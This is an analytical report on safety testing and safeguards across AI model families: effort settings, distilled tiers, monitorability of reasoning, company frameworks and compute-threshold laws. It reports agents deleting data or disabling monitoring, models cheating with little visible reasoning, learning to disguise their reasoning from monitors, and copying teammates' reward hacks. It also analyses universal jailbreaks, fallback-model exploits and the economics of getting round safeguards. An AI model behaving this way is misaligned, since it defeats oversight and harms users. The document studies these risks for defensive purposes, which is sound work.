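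Extra thinking did not fully make up for even mild quantization. With 2,048 thinking tokens (19.1 seconds), the 8-bit version of the smaller model scored 1.4 points lower than the original did with 1,024 (14.9 seconds), although that gap is less than one prompt out of 60 and could be noise. A bigger worry is that Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, both supplied the training reward and graded the test, so the models may have partly learned to produce answers that Llama Guard rates as safe. The 30-point fall is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the exact benefit of longer reasoning is uncertain.

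The 2026 evidence on agents is less favourable to high effort. OpenAI had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue partly finished coding tasks from its staff, using simulated tools, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI found no level 4 behaviour from Sol in the simulation or in its monitoring of real internal use.

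OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest effort settings, which its staff use widely. Instructions that stress persistence can make the problem worse. This is plausible, but the simulation compared two models and did not isolate the effect of effort. A direct test would run Sol on the same tasks at low, medium and max effort and count the level 3 actions at each setting. OpenAI published results by effort setting for many of its capability tests, but its tables of refusals and overwriting give one score per tier.

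### Reading a model's reasoning

Effort also affects how easily a monitor can catch misbehaviour. OpenAI measures this *monitorability* by having a second model, GPT-5 Thinking, read a record of the first model's work and judge whether it has a certain property, such as having damaged the user's files. The score combines the share of bad cases that the monitor catches with the share of good cases that it correctly clears:

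score = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the good cases.

Monitorability generally improved as reasoning grew longer. Monitors that could read Sol's reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. Sol and GPT-5.5 had about the same monitorability on average. So high effort may produce more misbehaviour in a long task while making each case easier to catch, provided a monitor reads the reasoning.

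Models may write little reasoning at low effort. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it reasons before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. A company that monitors its flagship model by reading its reasoning can't assume that the same method will work on a fast tier set to answer almost immediately.

A model might also learn to hide its intentions. To check for this, OpenAI told models to change how they reasoned, for example by avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. With about 5,000 tokens of reasoning, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra's rate was low, like those of earlier models, and OpenAI did not test Luna. Longer reasoning is harder to control, other things being equal. The flagship, Sol, is the tier to monitor most closely for this, although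 a 1.3% success rate is far from reliable concealment.

### Do weaker models do less damage?

Misbehaviour may matter less in a weak model. If Luna cheats or oversteps its instructions, it has less skill to cause serious harm. This argument is strong for hacking. Pogorelec reports that a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of challenges on a test of multi-stage cyber operations, against 67.6% for Opus 5.5. If both models attacked a company, Opus would be far more likely to succeed. AISI similarly argues that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if the rate stays the same, because stronger models may cheat in more damaging ways that are harder to detect.

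The argument is weak for harms that depend on a model's permissions. Deleting a database takes one command, and the data loss is the same whether Sol or Luna runs it. The same goes for sending private files to an attacker who has hidden instructions in a web page. For these harms, a cheap model with broad access is more dangerous than a flagship with read-only access.

Cheap models also do more work for the same money. At launch prices, a customer could run five times as many tasks on Luna as on Sol, assuming equal token use. With the failure rates from the overwriting test, the ratio of failures would be

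(5 × 27%) ÷ 17% ≈ 8.

Luna's overwrites would do less total damage than Sol's only if a typical one did less than an eighth as much damage. OpenAI designed the test to be hard, so neither model fails this often in ordinary use, but the ratio could be similar. Companies may give cheap models less important work, which would reduce the damage.

The damage may also spread beyond the cheap model, because Anthropic offers Haiku 5.5 as a subagent that does coding work for Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, and the larger model may build on that work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

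Cheats still influenced other agents after an AI reviewer had rejected them, and 34% of the agents that saw a rejected cheat went on to cheat. The habit also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. These experiments don't establish that a weak tier can lead a strong one to cheat. Until someone tests that, a developer should check mixed teams as well as each tier alone, and keep rejected work out of the record that other agents read.

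### What to repeat and what to sample

Developers should repeat tests of overwriting, prompt injection, cheating and long sensitive conversations in full for every tier, because the results differ between tiers and don't consistently rise or fall with size. They should also repeat refusal tests for every tier, because these are cheap to run and similar results aren't guaranteed. The GPT-5.6 tiers happened to score alike on biology, but the R1 students kept their safety to different degrees even though they learned from the same teacher. Developers should run all of these tests again for each new version of a tier and each heavily quantized copy.

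It would be wasteful to run everything at every effort setting. With three tiers and six settings there are 18 combinations. A developer could run the full set at two settings per tier, the default and the one likely to be worst, and a tenth of it at the other four. That comes to

3 × (2 + 4 × 0.1) = 7.2 full tests,

which is 40% of the cost.

The worst setting depends on the behaviour. For refusals it is probably the lowest effort, at which the model reasons least about its rules. For agents it may well be the highest, on long tasks with a large token budget and an obstacle that makes the model more likely to overstep. Monitorability needs a full test at low effort, where there is the least reasoning to read. OpenAI ran its simulated deployments at the mix of efforts that people use, which is a good way to estimate average behaviour but can hide a bad setting that few people choose.

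The smaller samples can reveal only large changes. If a model normally answers 95% of prompts safely, a sample of 100 has a standard error of about 2 points. That is precise enough to easily detect a fall like the one from 40% to 10% under 4-bit quantization, but not the 0.7-point difference between the GPT-5.6 tiers on severe biology requests. If a sample scores more than about 5 points below the full test, the developer should run the full test at that setting before offering it to customers.

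## What company frameworks and laws require for variants of a model

A developer can choose whether to use a sampling plan like this, but its published safety framework and the law set the minimum by determining when a variant of a model needs a new assessment. Most of these rules concern "models" or "deployments" and rarely mention effort settings, so applying them to a model family takes some interpretation.

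Three invented cases show where that matters. Suppose a developer has fully tested a flagship and then does one of the following:

- distils a small tier from it;
- adds a max effort setting to it, without changing its weights;
- adds a parallel mode that runs sixteen copies of it and selects the best result.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, and the evidence that the protections work. Because the rule applies to deployments, it can cover a new product built on old weights.

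The framework gives four examples of what it covers:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
- agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use them;
- significant changes to how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply;
- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

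OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

A footnote applies a weaker form of the rule-out argument to the small tier. If OpenAI has found that a model does not reach High capability, models that it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their capability has risen significantly.

The footnote's exemption does not apply when the teacher has reached High. All of OpenAI's recent flagships have reached High in biology, so their students are no longer exempt in that category. Students could still be exempt in AI self-improvement, where Sol, Terra and Luna were all below High. A student of a High model can avoid a new assessment only if the existing Safeguards Report already addresses the student's risks. That is plausible if OpenAI puts the same safeguards on both models, but not if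 the cheaper tier gets weaker ones.

Covering distilled models only when their capability rises unexpectedly is circular, because OpenAI has to test a model to find out whether it has. Every covered model first goes through automated "Scalable Evaluations". The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has reached a threshold, has not reached it, or needs a "deep dive", such as expert testing or laboratory studies. An assessment without a deep dive can be fairly quick, so running the automated tests on every new tier would add little work for OpenAI.

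OpenAI's framework requires tests to use "the highest-capability tier of system settings", the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, though it does not mention effort settings by name. Once OpenAI adds a higher setting, its old results no longer meet that standard. It must then test again unless the old report still reasonably applies. After a small gain from extra thinking, the report would still apply if it had put the flagship far below High, but not if it had put it just below. If the flagship is already High at every setting, the only open question is whether it reaches Critical.

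The case for a new assessment is stronger for a parallel mode, which could count as a major new feature or, if the copies work as agents, as an agent that advances the frontier. OpenAI could still reuse its old results if the original tests included a parallel search of similar size.

### The unfinished revision

When OpenAI published this version, it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after the first warning about Astra and a break-in by another unreleased OpenAI model into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But when OpenAI rated Astra Critical two weeks later, it still linked to the 2025 version.

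The plans published so far concentrate on training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would not cover a new max setting or a new parallel mode, since neither needs a training run. It could also miss a small model trained only on a teacher model's answers. OpenAI would need a separate trigger for documenting the safety of changes it makes after training.

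OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets an interim rule based on the capability of its Sol tier. It requires extra monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher". This would cover a distilled tier that matched Sol, however small or cheap it was. Deciding what counts as a match is difficult, because which of two models is more capable can change as the token budget grows.

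### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers every model that is publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It sets out the evidence on each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December 2026.

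Risk Reports therefore cover a distilled tier however weak it is, though perhaps as part of a group. The coverage could come nearly seven months after the tier's release, if Anthropic released it the day after one report's coverage date, published that report 30 days after that date, and took six months to publish the next. That is long enough for some cheap models to catch up with an earlier flagship. The system cards Anthropic publishes with new models can fill part of the gap.

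Anthropic must publish an analysis outside this schedule when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. A small model will almost never meet this test, because it is compared with Anthropic's strongest model. This comparison is sound for ruling out dangerous capabilities, but it is less suitable for misaligned behaviour, which the policy also covers, because a weaker model can behave worse than a stronger one.

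Anthropic's policy has no rule for effort settings or parallel modes. A higher setting could make a model significantly more capable, but the off-schedule rule applies to the release of a model, and Anthropic could reasonably say it had released only a setting. It would be better to apply the rule to the strongest configuration Anthropic sells. This would not require new procedures, since the policy already commits Anthropic to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk.

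An older version of Anthropic's framework, from October 2024, did require the company to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training. Effective compute combines the amount of training compute with the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both gives a ninefold increase. A max reasoning-effort setting changes neither, so adding one would not count towards the fourfold increase. The six-month limit would eventually have prompted another assessment, but because of the time elapsed rather than the new setting.

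Google's separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is the company's best precedent for giving a parallel reasoning mode a new assessment. Google's Critical Capability Levels depend on how much expected harm a model adds, and a new mode can change that amount as easily as new weights can.

### Rules in the European Union and the United States

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements. It is both the safety framework that OpenAI has to publish under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and a public summary of the framework it keeps under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

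The legal framework covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cheap tier could therefore pose a risk that is covered by the law but not by OpenAI's rules. The legal framework adds two risk categories, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

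For models covered by EU law, OpenAI updates its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Its examples are further training that materially changes what a model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and serious incidents. A parallel mode resembles a new integration. Because these are only examples, a large enough jump in capability should also count, even if it comes from a max effort setting rather than further training.

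OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It will skip the update if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. The one-month exception saves work when the new model replaces the old one, but it is harder to justify if the old model stays on sale, as the July version of Sol did in Codex.

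The Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule lets a developer build on its earlier assessment of another model. The new model must raise no materially different risks, score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks apart from negligible differences, and have no other known feature likely to increase risk. A distilled tier will often qualify, but it should not if the developer ran the benchmarks at low effort and sells the tier at max effort, because the comparison would then cover only part of what the tier can do.

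The Code also requires evaluators to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage, and it lists adjusting inference compute as one technique. It calls for lighter tests at suitable trigger points, which can be based on inference compute. OpenAI's trigger points are the release of an updated model and any reason to think a model's risk has materially changed. Adding a specific increase in inference compute to this list would remove much of the doubt about max settings and parallel modes.

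When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding. If a flagship model was tested with up to 50 million tokens and four agents, the record could say that any product allowing more of either requires another test. Staff launching a sixteen-agent mode would then know in advance that they had to run one.

In California, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not set a threshold for substantial modification, but large developers have to explain in their frameworks how they decide what qualifies.

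That way of counting probably treats small tiers differently depending on how the developer made them. If the developer prunes or quantizes the flagship, it has modified an existing model, so the flagship's training should count. If it trains a student from random weights on the flagship's answers, the student is a new model, and on a natural reading only its own training counts. As a result, only one of two equally dangerous tiers could cross the threshold.

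New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The state later amended the Act to follow California's law more closely, so the distillation clause may not have survived.

The table applies the main rules to the three cases.

| Rule | Distilled small tier | New max effort setting | New parallel mode |
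|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Usually no new safeguards if the teacher is below High; otherwise assess unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks | Assess if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | Assess if it is a major feature that the old reports do not fit, or an agent that advances the frontier |
| Anthropic's policy | Include in the next Risk Report, perhaps in a group | No specific trigger | No specific trigger |
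| EU Code | Can rely on an earlier assessment if "similarly safe or safer" | Update the report if capability materially changes | Update the report if capability or risk materially changes |
| California's SB 53 | New report if the tier's counted training exceeds 10^26 operations | New report only if it makes a "substantially modified version" | New report only if it makes a "substantially modified version" |

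None of these rules clearly requires a full new assessment in all three cases, and most leave the decision to the developer. They cover the max setting least well, although it may be the easiest of the three to test, because the developer can rerun its old tests with one option changed.

### Why training-compute thresholds miss variants

Both California and the EU use training compute to decide which models get the closest attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on a compute threshold.

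Suppose the flagship took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the developer trains a student from random weights with a tenth as much compute. The student's 3 × 10^25 operations are above the EU's threshold but below California's. A student trained with a hundredth of the flagship's compute is below both thresholds.

Copying a teacher into an existing small model takes far less. DeepSeek trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama student on 800,000 samples. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, one pass through them took about

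6 × (8 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 2 × 10^20 operations.

The training step that passed R1's way of reasoning on to Llama used one part in 500,000 of the compute in California's threshold. Llama's original training used much more, but this step would add almost nothing to any count of training compute.

A max setting or a parallel mode adds no training compute. If the flagship is already above the threshold, the law still covers it, but the threshold doesn't show when to test it again. The problem is worse for a model just below the threshold. At the exchange rate estimated earlier, raising a model's inference compute 5.3-fold makes up for a 3.3-fold gap in training compute. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could therefore perform about as well as one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and run at low effort, but California's law would cover only the second model.

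Developers can also use the same training compute to produce a model that takes less computation to run. If they halve the number of parameters and double the training data, training compute stays the same but each token takes half as much computation to produce, so someone with enough compute for 50 attempts can now make 100. In the analysis for MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla found that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that makes the most efficient use of their training compute.

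The same analysis found that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The factor was 27 in an average that gave more weight to the firmer estimates and excluded one outlying group. At those rates, performance that takes $10,000 of inference today would cost between about $140 and $370 a year from now. A fixed threshold therefore lets through more and more capability at an affordable price.

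Toby Ord has also raised the problem that a developer could run a model for a long time to produce high-quality reasoning, train a better model of similar size on that reasoning, and then repeat the process. Each model might stay below a training threshold while the series kept improving. Ruiloba Portilla found that cheap inference and small models make this feasible, but could not tell from the data whether developers are doing it.

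### The case for keeping them

Compute thresholds have a practical advantage over capability tests. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and a regulator can check the figure against records without first agreeing on a test of biological-weapons capability. Capability tests need at least a partly trained model, and their results depend on the tools and token budget the model is given.

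Training compute also still limits what a model can do, because in Ruiloba Portilla's data extra tokens eventually stopped helping in every period studied. One of Ord's worries was that heavy inference could make a model trained with 10^24 operations act like one trained with 10^27. At the estimated exchange rate, that would take about

10^(3 × 1.4) ≈ 16,000 times the inference compute.

Few tasks would keep benefiting from extra tokens for that long. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that thresholds remain useful but should allow for some gain from inference. That allowance might have to be large, because on three science and mathematics benchmarks, learning to reason before answering improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. A lawmaker who set a threshold of 10^26 based on older, non-reasoning models would need to lower it to 10^25 to cover reasoning models of similar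 ability.

The thresholds that Ruiloba Portilla defends are much stricter than the ones in force. MIRI's proposed treaty would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24. It would also limit training after the initial run to 10^23 operations, which would cover a large reinforcement learning run on an existing model but not the DeepSeek example, which used about a five-hundredth of that amount.

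The best defence of the existing thresholds is that they are only a first filter. They pick out the models that need close attention, and capability tests then determine how dangerous those models are. The EU can also catch models the filter misses, because the European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities justify it.

A first filter can safely flag some harmless models, since testing will clear them. Missing a dangerous one is worse, because the law may then require no test. Lawmakers could largely fix this for small tiers by covering every model derived, by distillation or otherwise, from one above the threshold, and allowing a short assessment for those that are clearly weaker. Maximum-effort settings and parallel modes need a trigger based on inference compute or measured capability, because they don't change a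 model's training compute, so lowering a training-compute threshold would not account for them.

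## Whether to put safeguards only on the top configuration

After rating a model family, a developer must decide which configurations get the strongest safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers, account monitoring and identity checks. The simplest policy is to put them on the top configuration and use few safeguards on the cheaper ones. This works against harms that only the top configuration can cause, but it does little about harms that a cheaper one can also cause, because an attacker can switch to it.

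### The case for protecting only the top

New dangers usually appear first in the strongest model. When GPT-5.6 came out, Terra and Luna were about as good at ExploitGym as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which the public could already use. Terra and Luna were cheaper for attackers but gave them little new ability. However, OpenAI had rated both older models High in cybersecurity, so their similar ability is a reason to give Terra and Luna the same safeguards as those models.

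False alarms are a better argument for putting safeguards only on the top configuration. Cheap tiers probably handle most of a family's requests, and nearly all of those are harmless. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 80% of malicious requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 100 million requests, it would block 800 malicious ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but 80% is a realistic catch rate. On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring caught 80.6% of high-risk activity in cybersecurity and 94.8% in biology.

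False alarms can make a model noticeably less useful. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Fable scored about five points lower on a benchmark of long technical tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) notes that none of the tasks involved hacking, so Fable lost those points to cyber filters that intervened by mistake.

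Monitoring also adds proportionally more to the cost of a cheap answer. A half-cent check adds 5% to the cost of a 10-cent answer and 25% to the cost of a 2-cent one. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

A developer can avoid most of this expense by checking in two stages. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology or hacking, and only flagged conversations go to a slower reasoning model. If the first check costs a hundredth of a cent and sends 2% of answers on to the half-cent check, the average cost is

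0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.02 cents,

or 1% of a 2-cent answer. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave a cheap tier unmonitored.

### The case for protecting cheaper tiers too

All three GPT-5.6 tiers reached High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI had put safeguards only on Sol, the other two models would have lacked the protections its framework requires at that level.

Many attackers don't need the best model. OpenAI designed its cyber safeguards partly against "moderately skilled, low-resourced individuals and small groups" who attack large numbers of poorly defended targets. These attackers may get more for their money from a cheap model that often fails than from a flagship that usually succeeds.

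An attacker who can retry freely cares about the cost of a success, not of an attempt. On average,

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success.

Suppose a flagship costs $10 per attempt at a hacking task and succeeds half the time, while a cheap tier costs $1 and succeeds 8% of the time:

flagship: $10 ÷ 0.50 = $20

cheap tier: $1 ÷ 0.08 = $12.50

The flagship is six times as likely as the cheap tier to succeed on any one attempt, but the cheap tier costs less per success unless its success rate drops below 5%.

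The GPT-6 results suggest that this can happen in practice. GPT-6 Luna solved about half as many SEC-Bench Pro challenges as GPT-6 Sol. If an attempt with Luna costs a fifth as much as one with Sol, as Luna's tokens did in GPT-5.6, each solved challenge costs about 40% as much. But Luna never wrote a working exploit on the test of recently disclosed flaws, and a lower price doesn't make up for that. Luna probably solves mostly the easier challenges, so its low price helps an attacker who can use any flaw more than one who needs to break into a particular system.

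Suppose the developer protects only the flagship, and getting around the safeguards adds $500 to the cost of each success. For a task that only the flagship can do, the attacker's cost rises from $20 to $520. For a task that the cheap tier can also do, the attacker uses that tier and still pays $12.50.

The $500 could also be much lower. A *universal jailbreak* works on many different requests unchanged, so an attacker can spread its cost over many attacks. OpenAI concentrates on stopping these because serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and needing a new jailbreak for each would make an attack far more expensive. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, often within hours, though it could see the safety monitor's reasoning, which real attackers can't. If a jailbreak takes $2,000 of an expert's time to find and works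 for 1,000 successful attacks, it adds only $2 to each. OpenAI can raise the cost per attack by finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly.

### When failures are expensive

The cheap tier's advantage depends on failures costing nothing beyond the model's fee. In the example, the flagship fails once for every success, on average, and the cheap tier fails 11.5 times. If each failure costs the attacker another f dollars, the cost per success becomes

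flagship: 20 + f

cheap tier: 12.50 + 11.5f

The two are equal when f is about $0.71. If a failure costs more than that, for instance because the attacker has to set up a new server, the flagship is the better buy. The break-even point is the same for the cost of checking each attempt, and 71 cents pays for about a minute of a skilled person's time.

The number of attempts matters most when a computer can check the results and nobody notices the failures, as when someone searches for flaws in a program on their own machine.

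A developer can also penalize failed attempts by banning accounts. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker banned before it produces anything. The attacker then succeeds before being banned 82% of the time with the flagship, but only 42% of the time with the cheap tier. Attackers can open new accounts, but each one takes time and may require a new payment method. Bans can't limit attempts on the cheap tier if the developer monitors only the flagship.

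In laboratory work, the price of the model hardly matters. Biological experiments are costly, and OpenAI notes that errors compound from one step to the next. Suppose a procedure has five steps, and a person succeeds at each with probability 90% using the flagship's advice and 60% using the cheap tier's. The chance of completing the whole procedure is

0.9^5 = 59% with the flagship,

0.6^5 = 8% with the cheap tier.

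If each full attempt costs $5,000 in materials and time, a success costs about $8,500 with the flagship's advice and $64,000 with the cheap tier's. The gap is much smaller if the person can check each step and repeat only the ones that fail. At $1,000 a step, a success costs about $5,600 with the flagship and $8,300 with the cheap tier. A developer who relies on this gap to justify safeguards only on the top tier should therefore find out how easily a user can detect a mistake before finishing an attempt.

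### Is an effort cap a safeguard?

A developer might instead sell a powerful model only at low effort and treat that limit as a safeguard. But the limit applies to each answer separately, and a customer can request thousands of answers. A short program can send the model a task, run whatever the model suggests, and send back the result with a summary of the work so far. Repeating this can use a great deal of inference compute, even if the model reasons only briefly each time.

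Google's code security agent, CodeMender, calls a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, up to five times to produce one report. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) reports that this made it competitive with much larger models on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. Further calls kept turning up new vulnerabilities. This is only indirect evidence, because Google did not test a low-effort cap, but it shows that what a model can do in one call is a poor guide to what a customer can get from many.

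Splitting a long task into several calls adds few tokens. Suppose a task takes 16 million tokens and the developer limits each call to 1 million. The customer makes 16 calls, and each one after the first includes a 50,000-token summary. That adds 750,000 tokens, or less than 5%.

A cap is more effective when a problem needs one long, unbroken line of thought, or when the developer offers the model only through a chat app, which is harder to automate. It also forces an attacker to send more requests, giving monitors more to examine. These obstacles are useful, but a developer shouldn't give a model a lower rating because of them.

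Limiting each customer's total use would be more effective. With a limit of 2 million tokens a day, the same task would take eight days or eight accounts. The developer would have to verify identities to stop people from opening extra accounts, and exempt legitimate customers who need more. In most products, the effort setting is a way to control cost. Markovic (2026) notes in *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models* that customers who care more about price than depth can turn it down. Customers can also turn it up, so the setting does not restrain them.

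### Four designs in use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have tried several ways of dividing access and safeguards.

| Design | What the public gets | What vetted users get |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 at general release | All three tiers, with extra classifiers on Sol and Terra | Fewer restrictions on approved biology and security work |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Nothing | All three tiers |
| Claude Fable and Mythos | Fable, with a weaker model answering many blocked requests | Mythos, the same model with some safeguards lifted |
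| Gemini Flash and Flash Cyber | Flash, with safeguards against misuse for hacking | Flash Cyber |

All three GPT-5.6 tiers have the two-stage monitoring described above. Sol and Terra also have *activation classifiers*, which look for patterns in the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. If a pattern suggests that an answer is harmful, the system pauses it and runs a second check to determine whether to block it. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model, so extending them to every tier takes extra work.

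This gives all three tiers the same basic protection and adds more for the stronger two. But it could leave Luna underprotected, because Luna also reached High in both domains. The older classifiers may be good enough for a model of its ability, but OpenAI's published catch rates cover the whole monitoring system and aren't broken down by tier. A simple check would be to run the same attacks against Sol and Luna and compare how many get through.

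OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. To reduce the inconvenience, OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This is safe if the second model can't do the dangerous task or has safeguards that will stop it. If it is just as capable of the task and has weaker safeguards, an attacker may be able to get the blocked help by retrying.

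OpenAI announced a preview of the GPT-5.6 family on 26 June 2026 and limited Sol, Terra and Luna alike to a small group of trusted partners. It did this at the US government's request and told the government which partners were participating. The general release followed 13 days later.

Restricting the whole family is a reasonable temporary measure because it can be done before anyone knows which tiers are dangerous. It also blocks a lot of harmless use. OpenAI reported that Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, so the restriction mainly kept people from paying less for ability they could already buy. OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default.

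Anthropic divides access by user and subject instead of by tier. It launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 as one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable was for everyone, and Mythos was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable, classifiers detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to distil the model, and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also planned to give some biology researchers a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber safeguards, so approval in one field would not give access to the other.

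The risk of this design is that any Fable user who successfully jailbreaks it gets access to the full model. Anthropic tested heavily for this, and an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Even so, a jailbreak technique soon led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that both were available again by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. If the remaining failures were random, an attacker who tried 100 times would still have up to a 63% chance of getting through, so Anthropic also needs to detect people who keep trying.

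Anthropic has two measures that help against attackers who send many requests. The first is to keep 30 days of traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This applies only to models of Mythos-level capability or above, although an attacker who relies on volume may well prefer a cheaper tier. The second is to charge for some blocked requests, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Customers pay for requests that the biology and distillation classifiers block before the model has written anything, which makes probing those safeguards more expensive. Anthropic doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage, and its false alarms are less common in the categories where it does charge.

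The fallback sends the most suspicious requests to an older model that may be easier to manipulate. Paddo reports that in one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, all the successful attacks came through the fallback model's answers. Anthropic also found Fable slightly less well aligned overall than Mythos, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. A fallback model must therefore both resist attacks well and be too weak to cause the harm in question.

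Anthropic has since switched most blocked requests in biology and chemistry to Opus 5, while Opus 4.8 still handles offensive hacking. Developers using Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves, and without it a blocked request stops. From September, Fable 5.1 could look for software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic still expected to redirect penetration testing and exploit writing to Opus models, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, are again one model with two sets of safeguards. Organisations can apply for Mythos through separate verification programs for life sciences and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

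Google limits Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small, cheap model, to governments and trusted partners because of what it can do in one domain. Google made it by training the ordinary 3.5 Flash further to find and fix software flaws. Restricting only the largest model in the family would not have covered it.

Popa and Flynn ran three models a fixed number of times on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Flash Cyber, which is restricted, found 55 confirmed issues, ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Ordinary Flash therefore found 85% as many as Flash Cyber. Flash Cyber did much better than ordinary Flash on another test, of critical and well-hidden flaws, so restricting it does deny attackers some capability. But the V8 result is also a good reason to put cyber safeguards on ordinary Flash.

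Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* describes two variants of a later model, built on the same core. The ordinary one has safeguards against misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Flash Cyber has looser cyber safeguards, so Google offers it only to trusted defenders. This is close to Anthropic's arrangement, but the public version costs only $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens.

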